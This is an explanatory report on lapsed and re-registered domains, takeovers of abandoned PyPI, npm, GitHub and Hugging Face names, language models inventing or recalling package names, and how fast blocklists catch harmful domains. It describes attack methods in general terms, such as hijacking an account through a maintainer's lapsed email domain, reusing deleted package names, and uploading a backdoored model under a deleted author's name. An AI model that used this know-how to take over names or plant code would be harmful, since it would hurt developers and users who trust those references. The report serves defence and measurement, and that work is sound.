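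In the third part of the same series, Infoblox describes other groups, called "scavengers", that buy expired malicious domains and inherit the traffic that earlier criminals had captured. A group called Shady Squirrel instead used a legitimate domain, through which a marketing start-up had delivered content to major news websites. The domain expired after a larger company bought the start-up, but the news sites kept the links in their pages, where they returned nothing for years. In February 2026 Shady Squirrel registered the domain and began sending the news sites' visitors to malware.

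### Re-registered domains that people still look up

Muzammil and colleagues tried to find the re-registered domains that still matter to users. Their system, EchoLoc, ran for 32 days from 11 July 2025 on data from Infoblox, which looks up domain names for large organisations. It worked in three steps:

1. Compare each current registration record with older ones. An older record with an earlier creation date means that the domain has been free and someone has taken it again.
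2. Check whether any Infoblox customer has looked the domain up since.
3. If Infoblox has no verdict on the domain yet, load the site and classify it.

In the third step, the system grouped sites that looked alike and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate one site from each group. A second program used that rating and features of the page to classify the site as malicious or not, and the system applied the result to the whole group. A security professional labelled 2,000 sites to train and test this program. In the test, 95 per cent of the sites it classified as malicious were malicious, and it found 95 per cent of the malicious sites.

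EchoLoc found 1.5 million re-registrations. Infoblox customers looked up 66,000 of these domains (4.3 per cent), and 9,171 of those (13.9 per cent) were malicious. That is at least 0.6 per cent of all the re-registrations. The true share may be higher because nobody examined the sites that no customer had looked up, and home users may well have visited some of them. The 13.9 per cent comes closer to the share needed for the fourth condition, misuse, because a domain that people still look up is more like one that a model remembers.

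The paper's abstract also reports 144.6 million "new domain registrations", which would make re-registrations only 1 per cent of the total. That is far too many to be new domains, since a month brings roughly 10 million new registrations at Infoblox's 2026 rates. The paper's analysis section calls the same number "total WHOIS registrations" (WHOIS is the public record of who holds each domain). It averages 4.5 million a day, which fits the paper's statement that the system retrieves records for millions of domains daily. The 144.6 million therefore probably includes renewed or updated records of existing domains. The count of re-registrations does not depend on this total, and at about 46,600 a day it is in line with the later Infoblox figure.

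Of the 3,841 malicious domains that Infoblox had not already identified, 3,039 (79 per cent) were gambling sites, 312 were adult sites and 308 were scams. The paper does not give categories for the 5,330 malicious domains that Infoblox had already identified.

A gambling site usually does less damage to a visitor than a phishing site. Someone who mistakes a phishing page for the real one can lose a password within a minute, while a visitor who expects a golf club and finds a casino can see that something is wrong and leave, and loses money only by choosing to play. EchoLoc treated gambling as a high-risk category, so its 13.9 per cent is not a rate of theft or infection. About 1.3 per cent of the domains it newly classified were openly labelled scams.

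Gambling sites can still do harm. The golf club in this example is real, and its domain dates from 1998. The site now offers a modified Android app with slot games, and modified apps often carry malware. Sable Squirrel's streaming sites also served malware, without any visible change. An assistant that cites sources can end up recommending a casino's page on a charity's old domain, as Digitaloft found.

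Two other cases involve the kinds of site that models are likely to have learned about. The official site of an academic conference, created in 2023, now hosts gambling content, and a blog of programming tutorials redirects visitors to a changing series of adult sites. However, more than half of the re-registered domains were first created in 2023 or later, and most of these short-lived names probably never collected enough links for a model to memorise them.

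About 80 per cent of the newly found malicious domains received at most a hundred or so lookups, while the busiest received 2.25 million, from 1,121 organisations. That count includes lookups from before the change of holder. The busiest domain had belonged to a content delivery network, a service that stores images and scripts for other websites, and many sites were evidently still loading files from it. The new holder redirected requests to a site for downloading social media videos, but could have sent altered scripts instead.

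### Researchers who registered lapsed domains themselves

DNS records show that someone looked up a domain, but a researcher has to control the domain to learn what they wanted from it. For *Domains Do Change Their Spots* (2022), Miramirkhani and colleagues registered 201 lapsed domains in 2019, at an average of $7.29 each, and recorded all the traffic to them between August and December.

The domains So and colleagues chose had been busy before they expired, but drop-catching services had left them alone. Drop-catchers take the names they want within seconds, according to a 2018 study by Lauinger's team that the researchers cite, so a name that was still free hours later had evidently not interested them. In the main phase, other buyers still took 57 of the 229 domains on the final list, or a quarter, before the researchers could register them.

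Every server on the internet receives automated probes, whether or not it has a domain name, so the researchers also ran 52 "placebo" servers without one and treated any visitor that contacted a placebo as a bot. They answered web requests with a "not found" page containing hidden links that only a program would follow. They counted visitors as residual trust if they asked for pages from the old site or if their browser behaved like a person's, unless something else marked them as bots.

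The domains received 651 million requests from 5.5 million internet addresses. About 229 million of these, or 35 per cent, were attempts to log in to the servers remotely, and the researchers found none from a genuine former user. The other 421 million were web requests. At least 51 per cent of the internet addresses that sent them showed residual trust, 44 per cent behaved like bots and 6 per cent were unclear.

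The 51 per cent gives the impression that half of all visitors to a lapsed domain are people looking for the old site. In fact, only 7 per cent of the domains had more than 1 per cent of such visitors, and a few very busy ones produced the total:

| What the domain used to be | Web requests | Internet addresses | Share showing residual trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service recording the use of university computer labs | 144 million | 52,000 | 87% |
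| Torrent tracker, which puts file-sharers in touch | 138 million | 2.5 million | 79% |
| Control server for malware | 55 million | 1.3 million | 28% |
| Service contacted by an Android vibration library | 23 million | 683,000 | 39% |
| Sports news site | 13 million | 133,000 | 16% |
| Gallery of tattoo pictures | 611,000 | 16,000 | 2% |

The first four received 86 per cent of the web requests. The tracker accounts for about three quarters of the addresses that showed residual trust, and the tracker, the malware server and the Android service together account for nearly all of them. In each of these cases the visitor was a program with a fixed address built into it, and its user probably did not know that it was contacting a stranger's server.

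These domains also had the clearest security risks. The holder of the tracker could have recorded who was sharing which files. The holder of the lab service could have collected data from many universities, and the holder of the malware server might have taken control of infected computers. Two more domains had belonged to a security company, which had used them to intercept traffic from infected machines, and another had been a backup name server for an internet provider in Georgia. One had supplied a script to cryptocurrency blogs, and at least one blog was still loading it more than six months after the domain changed holders.

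By comparison, the two sites that people would have reached through links had few genuine visitors. Those to the news site came from about 21,000 addresses, and its traffic died away within a month. The tattoo gallery, which Google still listed, had visitors from about 300. Traffic from programs was much steadier, and for several services it did not fall at all during the study.

A person who clicks an old link in a chatbot's answer is like the news site's readers, while code written by a model is more like the lab software. If the code loads a file from a lapsed domain, it will request that file every time it runs, on every computer where it is installed, until a developer notices. On this evidence, a few lapsed domains in widely used code could attract more visits than many lapsed domains in ordinary answers.

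The sample is a poor guide to how common such domains are, because the researchers picked names for their earlier traffic. Of the 201 domains, 42 had been gambling sites, 33 had been involved in crime, and another 60 had no identifiable purpose.

None of these studies shows whether a visit came from an AI system. So and colleagues collected their data in 2019 and sorted visitors only into bots, residual trust and unclear cases. If someone repeated the experiment today, a crawler that announced itself would count as a bot, but an agent that opened an old page in a full browser would probably count as residual trust, along with human visitors. EchoLoc's records reveal even less, since a DNS lookup does not show which program needed the name. A new experiment would have to compare the pages requested with the addresses that models actually give out.

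Email is another source of residual trust, but So and colleagues hardly tested it because they ran no mail server. Even so, one of their domains received 7.5 million packets at the port used for mail. SIDN's *Used domain names are valuable* points out that a new holder may be able to get into the previous holder's accounts on other services by requesting password resets. The security company watchTowr Labs also covers this problem in *The Perils of Expired Domains: We're Reading Your Email*, a post that Infoblox cites.

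### Certificates and other links that outlive a change of holder

A visitor cannot tell from the browser's padlock that a domain has a new holder. The padlock means that the site has presented a valid certificate, a digital document that ties a domain to a cryptographic key. Certificate authorities issue one to anybody who can show control of the domain, regardless of who held it before. Let's Encrypt, a free provider, issued certificates to So and colleagues for their domains. Encryption protects the visitor's data only in transit, so the new holder can read all of it.

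The old holder's certificate can also remain valid after a domain has lapsed. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues call these certificates "zombies". They collected 52.2 million certificates for newly registered domains between October 2025 and April 2026, and at any time about 2.7 per cent belonged to a domain whose registration had ended. Half of the zombies that ended during the study had lasted 75 days or more, mainly because most of the certificates were valid for 90 days. Certificate authorities can revoke certificates early, but they revoked only 4.3 per cent of the zombies. Servers were still presenting more than 192,000 zombie certificates months after the domains had lapsed, including 7,300 for domains that someone had re-registered.

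For a person who follows an old link, a zombie certificate is less dangerous than a dishonest new holder. The previous holder has the certificate and could use it only by diverting visitors from the new site, for example by tampering with DNS answers. The study also covered only newly registered domains, and nearly four in five of those that produced zombie certificates disappeared within 18 days, which suggests abuse or quick trials more than the loss of an established site. The problem should shrink as certificate lifetimes get shorter. Let's Encrypt plans to reduce its standard term to 45 days by 2027, and industry rules will limit all such certificates to 47 days by 2029.

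Other systems check who controls a domain only once. One of them is an older method of linking a domain to a cryptocurrency wallet through the Ethereum Name Service. Of the 1,882 links made this way, 425 pointed to a wallet whose owner no longer held the linked domain. A newer method from the same service checks the domain each time somebody uses the link, so it doesn't leave outdated links like these.

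Maven Central, a public archive of Java components, also checks control of a domain only once. A publisher who proves control of example.org may publish under the matching name, org.example, from then on. By March 2026, 4,842 of the archive's 31,853 domain-based names, or 15.2 per cent, relied on a domain registration that had ended. Anyone who re-registers such a domain can prove control of it and then publish new versions of components that other software may download automatically. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found 214 names with new releases after the domain had been re-registered. Those releases do not prove a takeover, because Maven Central does not withdraw the former holder's access and the original publisher may have made some of them.

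## Takeovers of abandoned package and account names

Maven Central ties its names to domains, but most platforms for sharing software issue names themselves, including package registries such as npm and PyPI (for Python). An install command requests a package from the registry by name and downloads whatever the name's current holder has published. If the original author has gone and someone else has taken the name, the same command downloads the new holder's code. A namespace takeover occurs when someone gains control of an abandoned package, account or model name that others still refer to.

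Li and Gao use "dangling reference" for both expired domains and missing packages. A domain lapses if its holder doesn't renew it, but a package name has no renewal date, so it stays with its author until the author deletes it or loses control of the account.

### A maintainer's lapsed email domain

The Python package ctx had only one legitimate version on PyPI, from December 2014. Its owner's account used an email address on a domain that the owner later let expire. Python Security's *Account Takeover and Malicious Replacement of ctx Project*, the official incident report, gives the timeline:

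| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2022 | Someone tries to reset the password of the owner's account |
| 14 May, 18:40 | Someone registers the lapsed domain |
| 14 May, 18:52 | A password reset succeeds |
| 14 May, 19:18 | The first malicious version appears |
| 21 May, 12:50 | The original version disappears from PyPI |
| 24 May, 10:07 | After several reports, PyPI removes the package, blocks its name and freezes the account |

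The attacker took over the account, which did not have two-factor authentication, 12 minutes after gaining control of the domain. The new code collected environment variables, settings that often include passwords and cloud service keys, and sent them to an outside server.

Python Security estimates that the malicious versions of ctx were downloaded 27,000 times. The package usually had 1,600 downloads a day, or about 15,000 over the nearly ten days of the attack. Python Security attributes most of the excess to mirrors, servers that automatically copy new releases. Requests from installers did not rise, and only one other package listed ctx as a dependency, so probably far fewer than 27,000 people were affected.

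The incident report suggested checking continually for lapsed email domains, and PyPI began doing so three years later. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) describes a first bulk check in April 2025 and regular checks since, at 30-day intervals. When a domain enters its redemption period, PyPI stops treating email addresses on it as verified and no longer sends password resets to them. Between early June and 18 August 2025, it withdrew verification from more than 1,800 addresses, about 1,500 of them in the initial round.

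For generic domains, redemption and pending deletion together last 35 days, so PyPI's check every 30 days should catch a lapsed domain before anyone else can register it. But a domain that a registrar auctions during the grace period never enters redemption. PyPI does not try to detect transfers without an expiry, because it assumes both parties have agreed to them. That assumption is wrong when a registrar sells a name whose holder stopped paying. In the .com data from 2016, nearly one in four quick changes of holder happened without a deletion.

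PyPI accounts active since the start of 2024 all use two-factor authentication, so a stranger who controls the owner's email would also need the second factor or have to pass a full account recovery. Dormant accounts are more exposed, and the ctx account had published nothing for more than seven years.

### Deleted package names

An attacker can take over a package's name without the old account if the owner has deleted the package. JFrog's *Revival Hijack*, a 2024 report by a software security company, found that a deleted PyPI name became available to other users immediately. JFrog tested this by publishing an empty package from one of its own accounts, deleting it and publishing a different package under the same name from another. Python's standard installer, pip, offered the second package as an ordinary update, with no warning that the publisher had changed.

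JFrog counted about 120,000 deleted packages whose names others could register. Excluding spam and malware, 22,000 of these had more than 100,000 downloads or over six months of activity. JFrog also reports an average of 309 deletions a month. At that rate, 120,000 deletions would have taken 32 years, so the average probably covers a narrower group of packages or a shorter period.

Package names disappear far less often than domains. At 309 removals a month, PyPI would lose about 3,700 names a year, or 0.4 per cent of the 857,000 it held in July 2026. Even if the true rate were twice as high, it would be below 1 per cent, whereas the .com registry was deleting about a fifth of its names a year in 2016.

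JFrog documented one real attack, on pingdomv3, a package for using a website-monitoring service. The package's author marked it as unsupported on 27 March 2024 and deleted it three days later. Almost immediately, a new account published the original code under the same name. On 12 April that account added hidden code that ran only on Jenkins, a server that builds software automatically, and fetched further instructions from the attackers. JFrog's scanners detected the change, and PyPI removed every version and banned the name. The attackers' aim is unknown because their server sent JFrog an empty reply. JFrog gives no download count for the malicious version.

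In late May 2024, JFrog ran a defensive experiment, publishing empty packages under 66 widely downloaded names whose original packages had been deleted. Three months later these had almost 200,000 downloads, of which 178,359 were of jaydebeapi3. Its author had deleted the original in April 2019, but a Python plugin for the IntelliJ IDEA code editor was still recommending it five years later in place of a popular package with a similar name.

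Mirrors can't explain most of those downloads, because they copy packages about equally often and the tenth most downloaded of JFrog's packages had only 395 downloads. The case is strong evidence that an outdated recommendation in a popular tool can send many requests to a name after its author has given it up, although the tool here was a plugin and not a language model.

PyPI told JFrog that it warns authors before they delete a project and prevents anyone from replacing a specific version of a package. PyPI's community began discussing a stricter policy in July 2022 but had not reached a conclusion by mid-2023. JFrog wants PyPI to ban all reuse of deleted names. Gooding (2024) adds in *How Socket Protects Against Revival Hijacking Attacks on PyPI* that PyPI had no way to mark a project as deprecated at the time, which gave authors a reason to delete old packages.

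### Renamed and deleted GitHub accounts

Whoever registers an unused GitHub account name controls the addresses that contain it. Li and Gao point out that some file-delivery services also build their addresses from npm package names, so these addresses can lead to a stranger's file if someone takes over the package name.

GitHub announced redirects from renamed accounts in *Repository redirects are here* (2013). Li and Gao explain that if someone registers the old account name and creates a project with the same name as before, the redirect stops working and old references lead to the new project. The references still work after the takeover, so the people who use them have little reason to check them.

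The best-known takeover of a GitHub account involved phpass, a PHP library, in the same month as the ctx takeover. According to *PyPI Library ctx and PHP’s PHPass compromised due to account takeover*, from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), a software industry body, an outsider was able to take over the maintainer's GitHub account because it had expired. As with ctx, the altered code sent out environment variables. The Hacker News (2022) reports that both libraries were later gone from PyPI and GitHub. The person behind both takeovers defended them and claimed to have deleted the data, according to PortSwigger.

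CNCF says the phpass takeover reached roughly 2.5 million downloads, but this is probably the library's lifetime total on Packagist, the PHP registry, where it had been available since 2012. Risky Biz News' *Python and PHP libraries* reports that the library's owners had abandoned it and deleted its releases in September 2021, so most developers had already moved on. It is unknown how many developers ran the altered code.

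GitHub's username policy now allocates account names first come, first served, and the company refuses requests to release names that only appear inactive. An unused account is therefore safe from this kind of takeover as long as it exists. GitHub has a stricter rule for actions, the plugins used to build and test code. According to *Renaming a repository*, GitHub does not redirect calls to an action in a renamed repository, so the build fails with an error. This is inconvenient but safer, because developers learn that something has moved. The rule covers renamed repositories, but the hijack Li and Gao describe begins with a renamed account.

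### Model authors on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models, datasets and small applications. Programs identify a model by its author's name followed by the model's name, as in the made-up example AIOrg/Translator_v1. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, a post for Unit 42, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) report that anyone could take an author's name after its holder deleted the account.

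If a Hugging Face model is deleted along with its author's account, programs that download it fail until someone recreates it. If the author transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one, Hugging Face redirects requests to the new location and programs keep working. If a stranger then registers the old name, the redirect breaks and users receive the stranger's model with no interruption.

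Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that let customers run Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered one of the deleted author names and uploaded a model with the same name as the original, containing code that connected back to their computers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments running them. On Google's service this was a container with limited reach, while on Microsoft's they obtained the permissions of the deployed endpoint.

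Saraf and Balassiano also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects, and they found several affected models on Kaggle, Google's data science site. They report no attack by anyone else and no affected customer. Their employer sells security assessments for AI systems.

The researchers told Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and prevents customers from deploying them on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano mention no similar change at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and say the risk still exists.

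Hugging Face's *Repository Settings* explains who may rename or transfer a model but not what happens to a deleted author's name. In *How to change your username*, a July 2026 thread on the company's forum, a user helping someone who wanted to rename an organisation searched the documentation and found no statement on whether an old name stays reserved. It is therefore unclear whether the behaviour that Unit 42 found has changed.

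*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) found a related problem with applications that Hugging Face hosts and other websites embed. The researchers saw 5,069 applications deleted over 30 days in April and May 2025. Nine websites (5.92 per cent, which implies a group of about 152) still embedded a deleted application whose address another user could claim. The researchers call this a lower bound. The problem affects applications with a hyphen in their names, which are nearly half of the 938,602 studied. Hugging Face owns the domain in these addresses throughout, so checking domain records would not reveal the problem.

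### Names that models invent and names they remember

Most research on language models and package names concerns names that the models invent. The standard measurement is by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. On average, 5.2 per cent of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7 per cent for open models. The output contained 205,474 different invented names. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43 per cent of cases and never in 39 per cent.

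*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found rates from 3.63 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini among five models from 2025 and 2026, about the same as the best commercial models of 2024. Models that people run on their own computers may do worse. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) flagged 179 of 823 package names from such models, or 21.7 per cent, but half of the flagged names existed and were flagged only for suspicious descriptions, so about 11 per cent of all the names were missing.

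Spracklen and colleagues also tested whether deleted packages explained the missing names. They compiled a list of 12,871 Python packages that had existed between 2020 and 2022 and had since left PyPI. The models produced 133 of them. The paper gives this as 0.17 per cent of the deleted packages, but 133 out of 12,871 is 1.0 per cent. The 0.17 per cent is the share of the 76,489 missing Python names that were deleted packages:

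- 133 ÷ 76,489 ≈ 0.17 per cent of missing names had once been real
- 133 ÷ 12,871 ≈ 1.0 per cent of deleted packages came up in the models' code

The first figure supports the researchers' conclusion that deleted packages are a negligible source of invented names. The second is more relevant to recall, since about one deleted package in a hundred came up in a test not designed to find them. Developers still using the old software may ask for the same names.

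*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* found that models also suggested at least 37 names of packages that had once existed, compared with 2,282 invented names. Of the 37, 13 were npm names that had belonged to malware and were now placeholders held by npm, 14 were npm names of packages withdrawn before the test, and ten were PyPI names with records of malware from before 2026. The true total is probably higher than 37, because the study's checks gave the same result for a harmless package deleted from PyPI as for one that never existed.

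The paper calls such names natural targets for attackers, but this is doubtful for the 13 placeholders because npm holds those names itself. Socket, a security company, reviewed an earlier list from the study and classed the one placeholder on it as impossible to exploit. PyPI may also have blocked the ten malware names, as it did with ctx and pingdomv3. The withdrawn npm packages are more plausible targets.

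Newcomers had registered only 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1 per cent) after about six months, and one of those packages carried malware. Because of a mistake by the study's author, a list of the 104 names that all five models invented was public from 30 April 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. Only one of the 104 was registered, about the same rate as for unpublished names, but the test was too small to detect a rise to less than about 10 per cent.

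In 2016, buyers re-registered about 16 per cent of lapsed .com domains within five months. An invented package name has no old visitors and little resale value, so it doesn't attract the ordinary buyers that lapsed domains do.

Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a harmless experiment in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a package in January 2024 under a name that models kept inventing. The package had 30,000 downloads in three months. Judging by JFrog's figures, this is probably too many to come from mirrors alone. But some people may have reached the name without a model, because it differs only slightly from the correct install command for a real tool.

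### Known victims of a model's recall

There is no published case of a victim reaching a taken-over package, account or model name because a language model remembered it. The ctx and phpass takeovers happened before ChatGPT was released. JFrog identified no victim of pingdomv3, and only Unit 42's researchers are known to have deployed the replaced Hugging Face models. The coding agent described earlier, which contacted researchers' server within an hour, had taken the missing package name from a company's own files.

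The nearest case is the editor plugin that kept recommending jaydebeapi3. If a model kept recommending a deleted package, the registry's download count would rise in the same way, but it would not show why people requested the package. The lack of known victims is therefore weak evidence that there are none. Coding agents' records would be more useful, because they can show whether a name appeared in a page the agent had read or only in the model's own output.

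### Freezing a name

The platforms differ in what they do with a name that its owner gives up, and only some of their rules are public:

| Platform | After the owner gives up the name | Known blocks or safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Open to others at once, as of 2024 | Bans names after attacks, and refuses others on an unpublished list |
| npm | Withdrawn names are likely targets, according to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* | Keeps names of removed malware as placeholders |
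| GitHub | Old account name open to registration, according to Li and Gao | No redirect for actions in renamed repositories |
| Hugging Face | Author name open to others, as of 2025 | No public rule on reserving old names |
| Generic domain registries | Released to anyone at the end of pending deletion | No general block on lapsed names |

A software platform controls all of its names and can permanently refuse to reissue one, as PyPI already does widely. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* describes an earlier disclosure to PyPI of a list that included about 120 invented PyPI names. PyPI replied that outsiders could register 41 of them, so its existing rules blocked around two thirds.

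The domain system, by contrast, is designed to release names. The only way to keep others from taking a lapsed domain is to register it and pay the fee every year. Domains cost So and colleagues about $7 each. Publishing a package is free, which let JFrog reserve 66 package names in a week without paying PyPI.

Freezing a name also has a drawback. PyPI did not restore the original version of ctx because its policy treats deletions as final, so software that relied on the harmless version could no longer download it from PyPI. But freezing the name also stopped PyPI from supplying the malicious code. A harmful website on a re-registered domain can stay reachable until a registrar, registry or hosting company acts, and in the meantime visitors depend on the blocklists in their browsers and networks.

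## How quickly blocklists catch a harmful domain

A blocklist protects visitors only after somebody has found a harmful site and added it. Published figures for blocklist latency, the time between a harmful site's appearance and its listing, range from under four hours to more than nine months. Much of this variation exists because researchers start counting at different moments.

### How a site gets onto a list

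Most blocklists depend on reports. *PhishLang* (Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2024) describes two that use reports from the public. PhishTank shows a reported address immediately but labels it as phishing only after its community has checked it, while OpenPhish checks an address before adding it. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), whose members include banks, internet providers and security companies, pools addresses from many sources.

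Google Safe Browsing covers Chrome, Firefox and Safari, and Microsoft SmartScreen covers Edge, so nearly 95 per cent of internet users have one or the other by default. Besides blocklists, both use software that looks for signs of phishing in the page itself. In earlier research that Saha Roy and Nilizadeh cite, Safe Browsing caught only 14 per cent of phishing sites without help from Google's servers.

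Blocklists rarely add a domain just because someone has registered it. *DarkDNS* (Sommese, Akiwate and colleagues, 2024) summarises research finding that lists generally added spammers' domains only after they had been used and reported. A dishonest holder can therefore delay a listing by showing a harmless page to the programs that check reports. According to Infoblox's *Dropcatch Scavengers* (2026), this kind of concealment is why the scavenger groups, with thousands of domains between them, had escaped notice.

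### Where the count starts

Suppose a club registered a domain on 1 March 2010 and later let it lapse. A stranger re-registers it on 1 March 2026 and puts up a fake login page on 20 March. The first blocklist adds the site on 23 March.

| Count starts at | Date | Delay until the first list adds the site |
|---|---|---|
| Registration by the club | 1 March 2010 | 5,866 days |
| Re-registration by the stranger | 1 March 2026 | 22 days |
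| Harmful page appears | 20 March 2026 | 3 days |
| First victim | 21 March 2026 | 2 days |
| First report to a list | 22 March 2026 | 1 day |

If a domain is re-registered on 1 March, the first blocklist adds it on 23 March and another adds it on 27 March, the second list's delay is four days counted from the first list's entry and 26 days counted from the re-registration. Lever and colleagues counted their 692 days from the domain's expiry, so the figure includes any time when nobody held the name.

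The delay that matters to a visitor starts when the harmful page appears. Outsiders can seldom tell when that happened, but registration dates are often public, so many studies measure the delay from registration instead.

Two 2020 studies by Oest and colleagues are still often cited. *Sunrise to Sunset* found that the average phishing campaign lasted 21 hours from its start to its last victim. *PhishTime* found signs of phishing that blocklists could not detect and recommended wider use of reports that include evidence. A widely repeated figure from earlier research is that 75 per cent of victims reach a phishing page before anyone detects it.

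These figures describe attackers who send a link to many people at once. A model's answers probably bring visitors more slowly, for as long as the model repeats the address. If visits arrive at a steady rate over T days and a list blocks the site after L days, the share of visits that come before the block is

L ÷ T.

GPT-5 will have been in service for 491 days when OpenAI shuts it down. If a domain it recommends had turned harmful on the day of its release and a list had blocked it 30 days later, about 6 per cent of the visits would have come before the block. A 21-hour campaign would have ended before the block. For addresses in model answers, whether a list ever includes the site therefore matters more than whether it takes a day or a month. But slow traffic probably also means fewer reports, so the site may never be listed.

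### Delays measured from registration

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) covers 690,502 phishing domains that appeared on blocklists between July 2021 and October 2024. The median time from a domain's registration to its entry in APWG's database, which the paper describes as the earliest of seven lists, was 42.4 days, and the mean was 277.3 days. Elsewhere the paper gives the mean as 286.2 days, but this is probably a copying error, because the same figure appears as the mean for the ten most imitated brands.

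Neither number is a good estimate of how long a harmful page stays unlisted, because the data mix two kinds of domain:

| Kind of domain | Share | Median delay | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered by the attacker | 66.1% | 16.3 days | 206.4 days |
| Honest site that the attacker hacked | 33.9% | 86 days | 332.1 days |

If an attacker hacks a ten-year-old site on Monday and APWG lists it on Tuesday, the method records a delay of ten years. Among domains imitating Microsoft, almost half were classed as hacked, and the median delay was 440.4 days. Among those imitating the US Postal Service, a tenth were classed as hacked, and the median was 1.4 days. Hacked sites don't fully explain the difference, because domains imitating the Russian retailer Ozon had nearly as high a share of them as Microsoft's but a median delay of 1.3 days.

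Lim and colleagues did not treat re-registered domains separately, and they probably misclassified many of them. They classed a domain as the attacker's own if its name contained or resembled a brand, looked random, or belonged to a batch of similar names bought together, and classed all others as hacked. A charity's old domain re-registered by a phisher would normally meet none of these tests, so it would count as a hacked site. Some of the registration dates also come from archives that record when a name first appeared, possibly under an earlier holder, so a few of the longest delays may belong to lapsed domains.

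For the other six lists, the researchers measured the delay from the date APWG listed a site. The median delay ranged from 2.3 to 4.4 days for four of the lists, and was 64.4 days for Phishing.Database and 930.8 days for phishunt.io. However, the researchers began collecting these lists in May 2024, almost three years after they began collecting APWG's. Unless the lists supplied their own entry dates, a site that APWG listed in 2022 could seem to have reached another list years late, even if that list added it the same week.

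### What browsers block

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh counted from a report. Between September 2023 and January 2024 their software looked for phishing sites among addresses with newly issued certificates. They checked whether browsers and public lists already covered each site, reported the ones that were missing and watched for up to a week. These are the results for 1,595 ordinary phishing sites, leaving out those with special tricks to avoid detection:

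| Tool | Covered when found | Covered after the reports | Time from report to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 50.9% | 84.3% | 3.71 hours |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 34.3% | 74.3% | 5.85 hours |
| OpenPhish | 22.6% | 47.1% | 3.81 hours |
| PhishTank | 14.8% | 36.9% | 7.33 hours |

The times include only sites that a tool eventually covered, and Safe Browsing still missed about one site in six at the end. The times also reflect how quickly the tools respond to a prompt report from researchers, so a site that nobody reports could stay unblocked for much longer.

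A newer test gives lower coverage. *ReDence* (2026) checked 4,042 scam sites as soon as its own detection system had found them. Safe Browsing blocked 16.3 per cent, SmartScreen 15.2 per cent, Malwarebytes' browser extension 16.0 per cent and Norton's 20.1 per cent. At least one of the four tools blocked 61.2 per cent of the 934 sites that tried to steal login details, but only 17.4 per cent of the other 3,108. These rates imply that at least one of the tools blocked about 1,110 sites, or 27 per cent of the total.

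Most of the sites in the newer test were not phishing for logins, so Safe Browsing's drop from 50.9 to 16.3 per cent does not show that it got worse. The newer mix may resemble re-registered domains more closely, since 79 per cent of the malicious ones that Muzammil and colleagues newly identified were gambling sites. If browser lists treat gambling sites like other sites that do not ask for a password, most visitors to them will see no warning. Some of these omissions would be deliberate, because gambling is legal in many countries and a browser maker may not consider a casino harmful.

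### How many new domains reach a list

*Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* (2026), by the consulting firm Interisle, reports how many domains were blocklisted but not how quickly. Of nearly 85 million generic domains registered in 2025, 8.5 million, or 10 per cent, were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. Depending on their registration date, the domains had between four and a half and more than 16 months to be listed. Interisle projects a total of 16.8 million after adding future listings and related domains that the lists have missed.

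The rate varies widely by domain ending. According to Domain Name Wire's *What percentage of new domain registrations are for malicious purposes* (2026), it was 4.9 per cent for .com, 4.0 per cent for .org and 35 per cent for .top.

CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals, and What It Doesn’t, About DNS Abuse* objects that Interisle counted every listing, including those that the lists' operators do not tie to a specific harm. The 10 per cent is therefore safer to read as the share of domains that were listed than as the share proven to be criminal. The figure also combines brand-new names with re-registered ones. If re-registrations were as common in 2025 as Infoblox found in early 2026, when they were nearly a fifth of new generic registrations, the 85 million would include about 17 million of them. Interisle's headline rate can't show whether lists catch re-registered names more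 or less often than brand-new ones.

### How long a listed domain stays up

A blocklist warns people whose software checks it, but a listed site stays online until someone removes it. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025), a study coordinated with ICANN, measured the time from listing to removal from the DNS for domains that phishers had registered. The average was 61 minutes and the longest was nearly 18 hours. The average was 70 minutes for 768 domains that the researchers also reported to registrars, so their reports made little difference.

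Lim and colleagues, by contrast, found that domains stayed registered for an average of 11.5 days after listing. Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of domains. Nosyk and colleagues used phishing lists from August 2023 to January 2024 and kept only domains that were at most 90 days old when listed and that disappeared within a month, so domains that never came down do not affect their average. Lim and colleagues used daily archives of registered names, which cannot show whether a domain was removed within an hour.

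The 61-minute figure may not apply to lapsed domains. Re-registration gives a domain a new creation date, so a lapsed domain could enter the *INFERMAL* sample if its new holder misused it within 90 days. But Sable Squirrel, the streaming group that Infoblox tracked, had held many of its domains for months or years before it used them to control malware. Those domains would be too old for the sample. So would most names that registrars auctioned without deleting, because they keep their original creation dates.

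Removal also requires a registrar or registry to tell whether an attacker has hacked an honest site or a criminal has re-registered a lapsed domain. Suspending a hacked site's domain would punish its owner, so the site's operator or hosting company has to remove the page instead. A registrar can suspend a re-registered domain without harming an honest owner, but if it sees only an old, familiar name, it may mistake the domain for a hacked site.

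Removing domains quickly does little to discourage phishers. Nosyk and colleagues found almost no link between removal times and the number of malicious registrations, and suggest that attackers can earn enough from a domain that is online only briefly.

### Good, bad or no reputation

Unit 42 argues that a newly registered domain passes most filters because it is not on any list, no threat feed has linked it to an attack, and it is too new to have a reputation score. Infoblox is more worried that an old name can keep its good reputation after it changes hands. Muzammil and colleagues seem to contradict both, since about 43,100 of the 66,000 re-registered domains that Infoblox customers looked up were already in the company's threat data.

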